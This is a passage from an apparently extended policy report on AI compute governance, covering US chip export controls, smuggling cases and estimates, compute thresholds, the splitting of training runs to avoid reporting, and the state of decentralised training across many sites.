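Newcomers to advanced chipmaking face obstacles in manufacturing, memory and software. A leading chip factory costs well over $10 billion and takes years to produce enough working chips. Memory often accounts for nearly half the cost of the most advanced chips, according to Kryś and colleagues, and a country that can make processors may still lack the memory they need. Nvidia also benefits from CUDA, the software developers use to program its chips. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, from the research group Epoch AI, describes the Chinese alternatives as bug-prone and poorly documented.

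### American export rules from 2022 to 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls, and sending a controlled chip to China requires a BIS licence. The rules cover American goods wherever they are and many chips made abroad with American technology, so they apply to TSMC as well as Nvidia.

| Date | Change in the American rules |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licence requirement for advanced AI chips going to China |
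| October 2023 | Tighter limits and a wider scope |
| December 2024 | New controls on high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment |
| January 2025 | Extra checks by chip factories and packaging firms; the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20, an Nvidia chip made for China |
| May 2025 | Decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
| July 2025 | End of the H20 restriction |
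| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for chips up to the level of Nvidia's H200 |
| November 2026 | Licences for chips going to five more countries, and for foreign data centres with large Chinese customers |

Since January 2025 the US government has eased the limits on what Chinese companies may buy openly, while tightening the rules on others who might supply them. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to stay within the 2023 limits. China imported almost $18 billion worth before the US restricted H20 sales in April 2025, equivalent in computing power to about 220,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). When the US lifted the restriction, China began limiting H20 imports itself.

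In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a faster chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) implemented this by replacing a presumption of denial with a review of each application. The rule limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to half the number shipped to American customers. The buyer must also check its own customers, to keep banned parties from using the chips remotely. Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that the rule could allow exports of up to one million chips.

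Regulators tightened controls on manufacturers first. According to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024), the December 2024 rule extended American authority to more goods made abroad. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gave chip factories and packaging firms new procedures for checking orders. A factory must now presume that certain advanced processors are controlled data centre chips unless it can show otherwise, which is easier if the government has approved the chip's designer.

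The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. It aims to stop people from using data centres in third countries to get around the existing limits, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Because of the risk of smuggling, sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters are exempt, though the exporter must report the sale. The rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have controlled some model weights as well as chips.

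### Duties that depend on training compute

Export controls restrict who can have chips, while compute thresholds put duties on developers who use a great deal of computing power, wherever they got it.

According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, the EU counts all computing used to improve a model before its release towards its threshold of 10^25 FLOP, including the generation of artificial training data. The AI Act presumes that a model above the threshold has "high impact capabilities", and its developer must assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can change the threshold, and can also put a model below it into the same category based on other evidence, such as test scores. A fixed threshold becomes outdated quickly as training runs grow, and Ansari cites a recommendation to raise the EU's to 10^26 FLOP.

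From October 2023 until January 2025, an executive order by President Biden required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, written while California was still debating a similar law, quoted an estimate by Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, that a run of that size would cost $70 million to $100 million. The order also required reports on any single data centre with very fast internal connections and a capacity of 10^20 operations a second, equal to about 100,000 H100s. American cloud companies had to verify the identity of foreign customers. President Trump revoked the order on taking office.

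In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with its own compute threshold, but the governor vetoed it. Two later state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, also use training compute to decide which developers have safety duties.

### False buyers and dummy servers

The court cases so far are about export controls. The largest concerns Super Micro, the Californian server maker. In March 2026 prosecutors in Manhattan charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* does not name the manufacturer, but it describes how the scheme allegedly worked:

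1. The defendants had a company in Southeast Asia order servers, supposedly for its own use, and helped it prepare false documents.
2. The manufacturer shipped the servers to that company through Taiwan.
3. A logistics firm repacked them in unmarked boxes, and they went on to China.
4. When inspectors came, the conspirators showed them "dummy" servers, which were non-working copies, in a rented warehouse.

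The Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that at least $510 million of them reached China in a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They also say the conspirators set up thousands of dummy servers to fool the manufacturer's compliance staff, and reused some for a Commerce Department inspection. Before that inspection, a security camera recorded Sun and another broker using a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the dummies.

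Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). Liaw denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026). Chang was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the case.

Smaller schemes used the same method. A criminal complaint described in the Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that in October 2023 three people used the names of companies in Thailand to order 750 servers, 600 of them containing a controlled chip, for about $170 million. In Texas, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling in October 2025. They had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips, according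 to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. Epoch AI counts 1,776 of their chips as having reached China. In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four more people, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology*.

Megaspeed, a data centre company in Singapore, is a less certain case. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but when Nvidia checked its sites it found servers equivalent to about 86,000 chips. Nobody has publicly explained where the other 50,000 are. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the next month, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed*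 (2026).

Singapore's police had also been investigating Megaspeed, over suspected false declarations about servers sent on to Malaysia. In February 2026 they concluded that there was too little evidence to show that its former chief executive had committed an offence. On 16 November the American authorities confirmed that their own investigation was now criminal. They have not charged Megaspeed, which says that it takes export rules seriously and has hired a law firm to count its chips. In the same statement, the authorities said that 17 people had been charged in six smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office.

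### How many chips reached China

Epoch AI estimates that all publicly alleged cases of AI chip smuggling to China totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The cases involving Super Micro and Megaspeed account for about nine-tenths of this total, and no trial has yet established how many of those chips went to China.

The researchers then allowed for smuggling that nobody noticed. The principle is

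total smuggled = known chips that reached China ÷ share of smuggling that becomes known

In a hypothetical example, if 150,000 known smuggled chips really reached China and a quarter of all smuggling is detected, the total is 600,000. The total rises to 1.5 million if only a tenth is detected, and falls to less than 190,000 if four-fifths is. Epoch AI used a range of 10% to 80% for the share detected, with a middle figure of 25%. It based that middle figure partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, so the assumption that most affects the estimated total is close to an informed guess.

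The researchers checked their first estimate by estimating sales within China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise. Journalists had found roughly 70 to 100 sellers in 2024. The researchers multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely sales of each and got about 700,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This would be about a third of all China's AI computing power. The two methods agree, but their ranges are so wide that they were almost certain to overlap.

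Earlier estimates were similar. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, extended that work to the end of 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. These estimates are not independent, because Epoch AI also used part of the think tank's method.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with the court cases, in which goods leave under false papers but arrive in a country that has no reason to hide them. But two countries' trade figures often differ for innocent reasons, and the dollar values don't show which chips the servers contained.

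Smuggling seems to have grown. Epoch AI's central estimate rose from 159,000 H100-equivalents in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025, partly because the H20 restriction pushed buyers towards the black market and partly because smugglers moved to newer, faster chips. The controls also raised prices by roughly 30% to 100% for customers of two dealers on Epoch AI's list. One dealer reportedly got $103 million for chips worth about $50 million at the manufacturer's price, and the other got $230 million for $180 million worth.

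### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also use chips in another country over the internet. Epoch AI left this out of its estimates because American rules generally allowed it as of April 2026, unless the customer was on a sanctions list or used the chips for a forbidden purpose. Most of this remote use was therefore probably a lawful way around the controls. The November 2026 rule includes claims that some earlier arrangements were already illegal, but Morrison Foerster calls those claims contestable.

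Under that rule, suppliers of controlled chips need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the data centre takes on such customers later. The limit for "significant" is 12 million points of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Running at full speed, they would take about five months to reach 10^25 FLOP. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

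Because the rule depends on what the supplier knows, it will work only if data centres find out who their customers are and who owns those customers. Banks have to do this under "know your customer" laws. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington needs a similar scheme to enforce even the rules it already had. For billing, cloud companies already record much of what a check would need, such as how many chips a customer uses and for how long. Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95% accuracy using signs such as power use and network traffic, without reading the customer's data. But researchers have not systematically tested this against customers who disguise their work. If one company turns a customer away, the customer can also try another company or another country.

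### Splitting a training run among providers

American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000. Someone who deposits $9,000 at a time to avoid the report commits a crime called structuring, even if the money was earned legally. Kryś and colleagues use the term "compute structuring" for the AI equivalent, in which a developer divides a training run among several cloud companies so that none of them sees enough of it to report.

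Suppose cloud companies have to report any customer who uses more than 10^25 FLOP for training. A developer splits a run of 4 × 10^25 FLOP evenly among five companies. Each company sees only 8 × 10^24 FLOP, so none of them reports it. The developer's own duties under the EU's law stay the same, because that law counts the total, but no cloud company would report the run if the developer stayed silent.

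A training run is harder to split up than a sum of cash, because its parts have to keep exchanging results. Newer methods need far less of this exchange. Kryś and colleagues think these methods make structuring, or splitting a run to avoid regulation, much more practical, though they are unsure how likely anyone is to try it.

Ansari describes a proposal for each cloud company to keep a running count of a customer's chip-hours and raise a warning when the count reaches a set fraction of the threshold. The company would not have to look at the customer's data or code. This would still miss a run split among many companies unless they compared their counts. American banks report to a single government office, which can add up one person's deposits at several banks, but cloud companies in different countries have no such office.

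The November 2026 export rule addresses part of the problem by counting the combined capacity of "linked" data centres that work as a single system. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider whether the rule would treat those sites as one, and whether to keep Chinese customers' computing separate. A customer who rents a little from each of several unconnected companies apparently stays under the limit.

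A developer can also stay under a compute threshold without splitting anything. In Harned's example, a company trains a large model above the EU's threshold, uses it to teach a smaller one (a technique called distillation), and sells only the smaller model in the EU. The smaller model is nearly as capable but took less compute to train. The Commission's power to judge a model by its test results is meant for cases like this.

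### Where offshore betting is a useful guide

The smugglers' methods closely resemble those of the poker companies after 2006. The poker companies' payment specialists invented online shops so that American banks would process deposits, and the chip smugglers used companies in Southeast Asia so that American manufacturers would ship servers. In both cases, prosecutors could charge the deception itself. Both groups also allegedly had help from senior people at the firms that were supposed to stop them, a bank's vice chairman in the poker case and a co-founder of Super Micro in the chip case.

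Foreign countries differ in how far they act against chip dealers. A dealer in China is as safe at home as a bookmaker in Antigua was. Singapore is more like Ireland in the Intrade case, since Singapore's police ran their own investigation of Megaspeed and have charged several people over other purchases of AI servers. The United States has pressed Malaysia to do more.

Renting is the part of the chip trade most like offshore betting. The customer stays at home, the machines are in another country, and the service needs a working connection and regular payments. If the data centre loses its licence or decides to stop the service, the customer loses access to the chips the same day, much as the 2011 seizures stopped Americans from playing on the biggest poker sites overnight. Smuggled chips need nothing more from the United States once they are running in China, and they can keep working for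 years, even if the smugglers are convicted.

The main difference between chips and bets is that chips are physical, expensive and countable. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about $31,000 per chip, if Epoch AI's estimate of 80,000 chips is right. Nvidia could send staff to count the machines at Megaspeed's sites and find a large shortfall, but nobody could count the bets that Americans placed in Antigua. The dummy servers show that a count can be wrong if the inspection is poor. But faking thousands of servers takes a warehouse and a crew, and in this case it left video evidence.

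New chip dealers can replace those police arrest, just as new drug markets on Tor replaced old ones. But unlike drug sellers, chip dealers all depend on the same few manufacturers. Nvidia cut off one of its big customers within about a month of a request for records.

A lawful alternative also has a different effect for chips than it had for online poker in France. French regulators were satisfied when players moved to licensed French sites, because they wanted to supervise gambling. Lifting the H20 restriction also seemed at first to reduce demand for smuggled chips, according to Epoch AI. But the chip controls are meant to limit China's computing power, and a legally sold chip adds as much to it as a smuggled one.

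### Chinese chips and Chinese models

China still makes few AI chips, although critics of the controls argue that they push it to make its own. Epoch AI estimated that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, would produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. Even that depends partly on stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. With only Chinese-made memory, Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI expects the memory shortage to ease by 2030 but Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind. A breakthrough in memory or chipmaking equipment would change these forecasts. The memory and equipment controls probably contribute to the shortage, though Chinese firms would have had a lot of catching up to do anyway.

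China's AI models are much closer to the frontier than its chips are. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, reported that it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800 chips. Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with the 2022 rules, and the 2023 rules then restricted it too. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were some months behind the leading American ones.

The controls may still have had an effect, since nobody knows how good Chinese models would be with unlimited chips. Chinese companies also had several sources of supply while the controls were in force, including H20s, smuggled chips and rented ones. The controls seem to have limited China's total computing power. Epoch AI's figures imply that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or roughly 9% of the world's AI computing power. Broadcom shipped about that much computing power in TPUs in the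 third quarter of 2026 alone, according to a later count by Epoch AI.

A share that small is a serious handicap for an industry that has to serve hundreds of millions of users, but it matters much less to someone who wants to train one powerful model. By Epoch AI's central estimate, the smuggled chips alone would fill 33 clusters of 20,000 H100s, and each cluster could perform 10^25 FLOP in about six days at full speed. Dealers sold many of those chips a few hundred at a time, so most are probably not in clusters that large.

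## Training AI across many sites: how it works and how far it has got

Universities, small companies and hobbyists own AI chips too, mostly in groups far too small to train a frontier model. The start-ups that pool such chips over the internet have so far trained only much smaller models.

### Why training normally needs one building

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, and one chip would take centuries to train it, so developers divide the work. In the simplest method, called data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model. One training step works like this:

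1. Each group reads a different batch of text and calculates how every weight should change to reduce its prediction errors. These proposed changes are called gradients.
2. The groups send one another their gradients and average them.
3. Every group applies the same average, which keeps the copies identical, and the next step begins.

Every exchange of gradients involves one number for each weight in the model. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report from the start-up Pluralis Research, compares the connections that have to carry these numbers. Chips in the same server exchange hundreds of gigabytes a second, and servers in the same building exchange tens of gigabytes. Volunteers' internet connections carry hundreds of megabits a second, roughly a thousand times less than the link between two servers. Messages also take tens to hundreds of milliseconds to arrive over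 the internet, compared with a few microseconds between servers in the same building.

Every chip must also wait for the slowest one before starting the next step. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, about one every three hours. A company that owns the data center can replace the faulty chip and restart from a saved copy of the model. Volunteers' machines may drop out every few minutes, so a run that restarted each time would hardly advance.

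Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates how long the exchanges would take for a model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion weights, also called parameters. It assumes an upload speed of 60 megabits a second, typical for a home, and 32 bits for each gradient:

time per exchange = 2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 8 days

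The 2 is there because each machine sends its gradients and then receives the average. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) in batches of 63 million, which makes about 235,000 exchanges. Those exchanges would take more than 5,000 years even if the chips did their calculations instantly.

Large companies can buy faster connections between sites. According to Kryś and colleagues, Google trained Gemini 1.5 and OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 in several data centres each, although neither company published the distances between them. The United States has a large amount of unused fibre-optic cable that could link such sites. Training in a few very large data centres with one owner is called distributed training. Decentralised training uses computers that belong to many independent owners and have only ordinary internet connections, so developers have to reduce the amount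 of data sent between them.

### Fewer and smaller updates

Arthur Douillard and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo in 2023. Each node trains its own copy of the model for many steps and then exchanges only the total change. With 500 steps between exchanges, traffic falls 500-fold. The exchanges in the DeepSeek example would then take about ten years, which is still too slow for training over home connections.

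The copies drift apart between exchanges because they learn from different text. The loss in quality was small in the original tests, but it grows with the number of nodes. Going from one node to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If every further eightfold increase has the same effect, a network of 10,000 nodes would need about six times the compute of a single site to train an equally good model, though this extrapolates far beyond eight nodes.

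Streaming DiLoCo, from 2025, sends the update for one part of the model at a time while the chips keep training, so they spend less time waiting. As a result, parts of each copy of the model are always slightly out of date. With 4-bit gradients, the method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

Developers can use fewer bits for each gradient, which makes the updates less accurate. They can also send only the largest changes. Nous Research, another start-up, built a training method that holds back small changes until they add up to a significant one.

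Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used a more extreme version called SparseLoCo. It keeps the 64 largest changes out of every 4,096, and sends each as a 2-bit number with 12 bits to record its position:

compression = (4,096 × 32 bits) ÷ (64 × 14 bits) ≈ 146

The nodes exchanged updates after every 30 steps, so each node sent about 4,400 times less data than in ordinary training. To limit the harm from leaving out some changes, each node saved them and added most of them to its next update.

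Nobody has measured how much capability models lose in total when trained with these methods at frontier scale. One indication comes from INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model that the start-up Prime Intellect trained with 8-bit gradients and 100 steps between exchanges. Epoch AI estimated that it was about as capable as Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B, a model from around the same time that used a similar amount of compute. This suggests that the loss is modest, though the two models also differed in size and training data.

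### Splitting the model between machines

DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require every node to hold the whole model. For Covenant-72B, each node therefore needed at least eight B200s, Nvidia data centre chips more powerful than the H100. Macrocosmos AI's *Orion-100B* puts the cost of such a node at about $50 an hour and argues that almost nobody can afford to join.

The alternative is to divide the model. Pluralis did this with Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters:

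1. Each contributor's machine holds one of seven stages, which are consecutive slices of the model.
2. A program called a trainer sends a passage of text to a machine in the first stage and passes the result to a machine in the second, and so on until the last stage makes its prediction.
3. The trainer sends the corrections back through the same machines in reverse order.
4. Machines that hold the same stage each adjust their own weights and occasionally average a small fraction of them.

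The intermediate results are normally far too large to send over a home connection, so Pluralis trained the model to compress them about 100-fold. The method is also more efficient for larger models, because doubling a model's width roughly doubles the traffic between stages but quadruples the computation, so the machines spend a smaller share of their time waiting.

Avraham and colleagues report that Pluralis-8B's prediction errors ended close to those of a comparison model trained in the usual way. Per unit of available computing power, the network processed 63% as much text as a cluster of H100s. In tests on a model with a billion parameters, quality did not suffer when the fastest machines were ten times faster than the slowest, but it fell when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging.

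*Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (Toth and Oprisa, 2026) tests a method that trains each part of a model separately, so that a machine training one part does not need corrections from the others. In a small test, the assembled model came close to one trained the usual way. In simulations of slow networks, quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of the updates arrived in time.

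### Reinforcement learning with remote workers

Developers often refine a trained model with reinforcement learning. The model attempts many problems, a program scores the answers, and further training makes the better answers more likely. Most of the computing goes into writing the answers, which each machine can do alone, apart from occasionally downloading new weights and sending back text. The weights it uses can be a few steps out of date, although the machines doing the training must then repeat some of the calculation with the current weights.

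Prime Intellect used this method to train INTELLECT-2 in 2025. More than 800 nodes helped refine QwQ-32B, an existing model with 32 billion parameters. The remote machines supplied four times as much compute as the ones that adjusted the weights.

Kryś and colleagues cite later tests in which INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from. They could not tell whether the cause was decentralised training or reinforcement learning more generally. Prime Intellect trained its larger successor, INTELLECT-3, in a centralised setting.

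### The largest runs so far

An ordinary training run takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The totals in the table use this estimate, except for INTELLECT-2, which started from an already trained model.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training text | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | Prime Intellect | 10 billion | 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
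| INTELLECT-2 | Prime Intellect | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | Not comparable |
| Consilience 40B, first run | Nous Research | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Pluralis-8B | Pluralis | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | Covenant AI | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

Pluralis had also trained an earlier 8-billion-parameter model, and one with 7.5 billion parameters on volunteers' machines, by the end of 2025.

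Covenant-72B used the most compute of these. Prime Intellect and Nous Research had approved the participants in INTELLECT-1 and Consilience, but anyone with suitable hardware could join Covenant AI's run. It took place on Bittensor, a blockchain that pays people in its own currency, TAO, for contributing to AI projects. Training began on 12 September, according to Templar Research's *checkpoint one*, a post by the developers. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, but never more than 20 at a time.

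Strangers might send useless or copied updates to collect the reward. To prevent this, a program called a validator tested samples of the updates to see whether each one improved the model, then chose which to include. It also scaled down unusually large updates so that no single participant could dominate the average.

Lidin and colleagues compared Covenant-72B with older models. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects with four options per question, it scored 67.1%. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in an ordinary cluster and released in 2023, scored 65.6%. Llama 2 was trained on nearly twice as much text, and it did better on some other tests, such as HellaSwag, a test of common sense (84.3% to 80.6%). INTELLECT-1 scored 32.7% on MMLU, and the Consilience model scored 24.2%, about what guessing would achieve.

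So decentralised training had roughly matched a good open model almost three years after that model came out. Clark (2026), in the newsletter *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it a bit old-fashioned in 2026.

The run probably relied on better connections than most homes have. Lidin and colleagues report that the nodes trained for 20 minutes at a time and then exchanged updates in 70 seconds, on connections limited to 110 megabits a second for sending and 500 for receiving. But with the compression described above, one node's update is about 2 gigabytes. Sending it at 110 megabits a second would take more than two minutes, and receiving the updates of 19 other nodes at 500 would take about ten. The connections must have been faster than reported, unless much of the transfer happened during training.

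Pluralis-8B came closer to a network of volunteers. Over 40 days, 330 nodes contributed, mostly with consumer graphics cards, and machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. But judging from the published speed and efficiency, the machines online at any one time together had about as much computing power as 40 H100s.

Orion-100B, from the start-up Macrocosmos AI, has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but parameter count alone doesn't determine how much compute a model took to train. BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026) reported in April that Subnet 3, the Bittensor project behind Covenant-72B, planned a model about 14 times as large.

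The subnet's participants produced a much smaller model that summer, with 10 billion parameters. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I* describes the contest behind it, which ran from 2 June to 10 August. Each contestant tried to improve the current best model through further training, and a new version replaced it if tests showed it was reliably better. Of 2,163 challenges, 203 succeeded.

### How far behind the frontier

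In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest open network, then training Covenant-72B, was running at 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second. It estimated that a frontier data centre, such as Microsoft's in Atlanta, runs at about 3 × 10^20, roughly 300 times faster. At those speeds, the network would take 129 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, and 3.5 years to reach 10^26, which the data centre could reach in about four days.

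These times are probably far too short for the network. Covenant AI's published figures imply a much lower speed. In one round, 20 nodes each processed 30 batches of 192 passages, and each passage was 2,048 tokens long. That comes to 236 million tokens, or about 10^20 FLOP, in just over 21 minutes:

speed = 10^20 FLOP ÷ 1,270 seconds ≈ 8 × 10^16 FLOP per second

The length of the run supports the lower figure. At the speed Epoch AI estimated, the network would have finished Covenant-72B in about six days, but training started in September and was still going in December. Epoch AI's estimate may be closer to the chips' theoretical maximum.

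| | Largest open network, Epoch AI's speed | Largest open network, speed implied by Covenant AI's figures | Frontier data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOP per second | 9 × 10^17 | 8 × 10^16 | 3 × 10^20 |
| Time for 10^25 FLOP | 129 days | 4 years | 9 hours |
| Time for 10^26 FLOP | 3.5 years | 40 years | 4 days |

Epoch AI estimated that the biggest finished decentralised training runs had used about a thousandth of the compute used to train Grok 4, one of the largest models at the time.

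### Whether the gap will close

The compute used in decentralised runs started very small but grew 600,000-fold between 2020 and the end of 2025, or about 20-fold a year. Compute for frontier runs grew about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year and close around the middle of 2031.

To see whether growth could last that long, Epoch AI looked at other networks that had pooled many people's computers. The largest volunteer project was Folding@home, which simulated proteins for medical research and reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second at its peak. A training network running at that speed for 100 days could perform 2 × 10^25 FLOP, about as much as it took to train GPT-4. Kryś and colleagues warn against converting Folding@home's speed directly into training capacity, because training AI is a very different kind of computing.

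Bitcoin shows how much people will invest in a network that pays them. Epoch AI valued the machines and buildings that maintain it at about $30 billion. That would buy an AI data centre of about one gigawatt, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. But Bitcoin's investors expected a return from a currency that already had a market, and a training network would have to offer something comparable.

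From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. With longer training runs as well, they could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute. Growth at the current rate could last three to six years, and the networks would catch up with the frontier only if it lasted close to six. Epoch AI forecasts that they will not reach the frontier this decade, but it expects their models to trail it by a moderate distance, because chips and training methods keep improving for everyone.

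Training across many sites could catch up faster because nobody has yet combined all the methods for reducing traffic. Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1's developers could have trained a model eight times larger over the same connections by compressing the updates further, and roughly doubled its size again by sending updates during training. Larger models also need more text, so these steps would allow about 64 times and then another 4 times as much compute, raising a run of 6 × 10^22 FLOP to about 1.5 × 10^25. Slow connections may therefore not be the main limit for some time.

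Chips are also plentiful. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the end of 2025, and the largest single site had less than 2% of them. Some of the rest must be idle at any moment. Reinforcement learning, which has become a bigger part of AI development, is much easier to spread over the internet than ordinary training. In the opinion piece *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, Brukhman (2026) argues that people who see the race as between the United States and China are missing a third competitor that is closing in.

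Growth in 2026 seems to have been slower than the trend. Another 20-fold increase would have meant a run of around 10^25 FLOP by the end of the year. Covenant-72B, which Covenant AI finished in March, used about a twentieth of that. If Orion-100B uses all its parameters for every token, it would have needed about 17 trillion tokens of text to reach 10^25, more than DeepSeek used for V3. One year with only a few runs is not much evidence, but the apparent slowdown fits Epoch AI's view that the hard part is finding enough chips.

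Kryś and colleagues also think the frontier companies would quickly adopt any method that works well over slow connections. A decentralised network might therefore match the compute used to train today's frontier models within a few years and still be far behind the frontier models of that time. This lag matters less for a fixed compute threshold, which an ordinary run can cross without being near the frontier.

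### Who could still stop a run

No training protocol was fully decentralised in mid-2025, according to Kryś and colleagues. Pluralis wrote that its 2026 run "was not decentralized and required specific Pluralis nodes", although the company hopes to remove the need for them.

Pluralis controlled much of the run. Its Authorizer program decided which machines could join, checked that they were running the right software, and assigned each one a stage of the model. Only Pluralis's own machines calculated the averages, because a volunteer who dropped out halfway would have spoiled the result. Newcomers downloaded their starting weights from cloud storage that Pluralis kept up to date. A court could probably have ended the run by ordering the company to switch these services off. This makes Pluralis-8B more like Napster, which depended on one company's index, than like BitTorrent.

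Pluralis also emphasises that no contributor holds the whole model. But the company's own machines saved copies of the stages, so it could presumably assemble the full model.

Covenant AI's run depended on several organisations. Participants uploaded their updates to storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and downloaded everyone else's from there. The validator decided whose work counted. Bittensor's blockchain recorded the contributions and paid for them. Twenty nodes at $50 an hour each cost $24,000 a day, and whoever owned or rented out those chips had a business to lose.

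In April 2026, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor, and its founder, Sam Dare, accused the network's co-founder Jacob Steeves of running the network alone, according to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026). Three people hold the keys to approve changes to the network, and Dare said that Steeves effectively controlled the group. Dare also alleged that Steeves had cut off payments to Covenant AI's projects and sold tokens to put pressure on the company. The price of Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15% within two hours.

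Steeves denied most of this. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said he had no power to stop payments and had sold less than 1% of his investment in Dare's teams. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the three-person group. Even if he doesn't, a regulator would need to find only three key holders to change the network. The founders of bZeroX had at least handed their program to a much larger group of token holders.

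Subnet 3 kept running after Covenant AI left, and went on to produce Teutonic I. Acting against a developer may therefore do less than acting against the blockchain that pays the participants, since few people would keep a $50-an-hour machine running for strangers without payment.

Regulators can also reach the people who fund these projects. Kryś and colleagues counted about $145 million in venture capital for six start-ups by mid-2025, including $50 million for Nous Research, $43 million for Gensyn and $20 million for Prime Intellect. The trillion-parameter run was to coincide with an American regulator's review of an investment fund that Grayscale, an asset manager, wanted to base on TAO. Needing a regulator's approval to reach ordinary investors gives a currency's backers a reason to obey the law, as a stock market listing did for PartyGaming.

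Pluralis has published its system's code, so someone else could start a run without the company. They would have to provide the gatekeeper, the averaging machines and the storage themselves, and find enough people willing to lend their chips.

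## Which enforcement tools would work against hidden training

Covenant AI and Pluralis trained their models in public, so a regulator would have known whom to contact. A developer who wanted to avoid a compute threshold would keep the run secret, and researchers disagree about how hard that would be.

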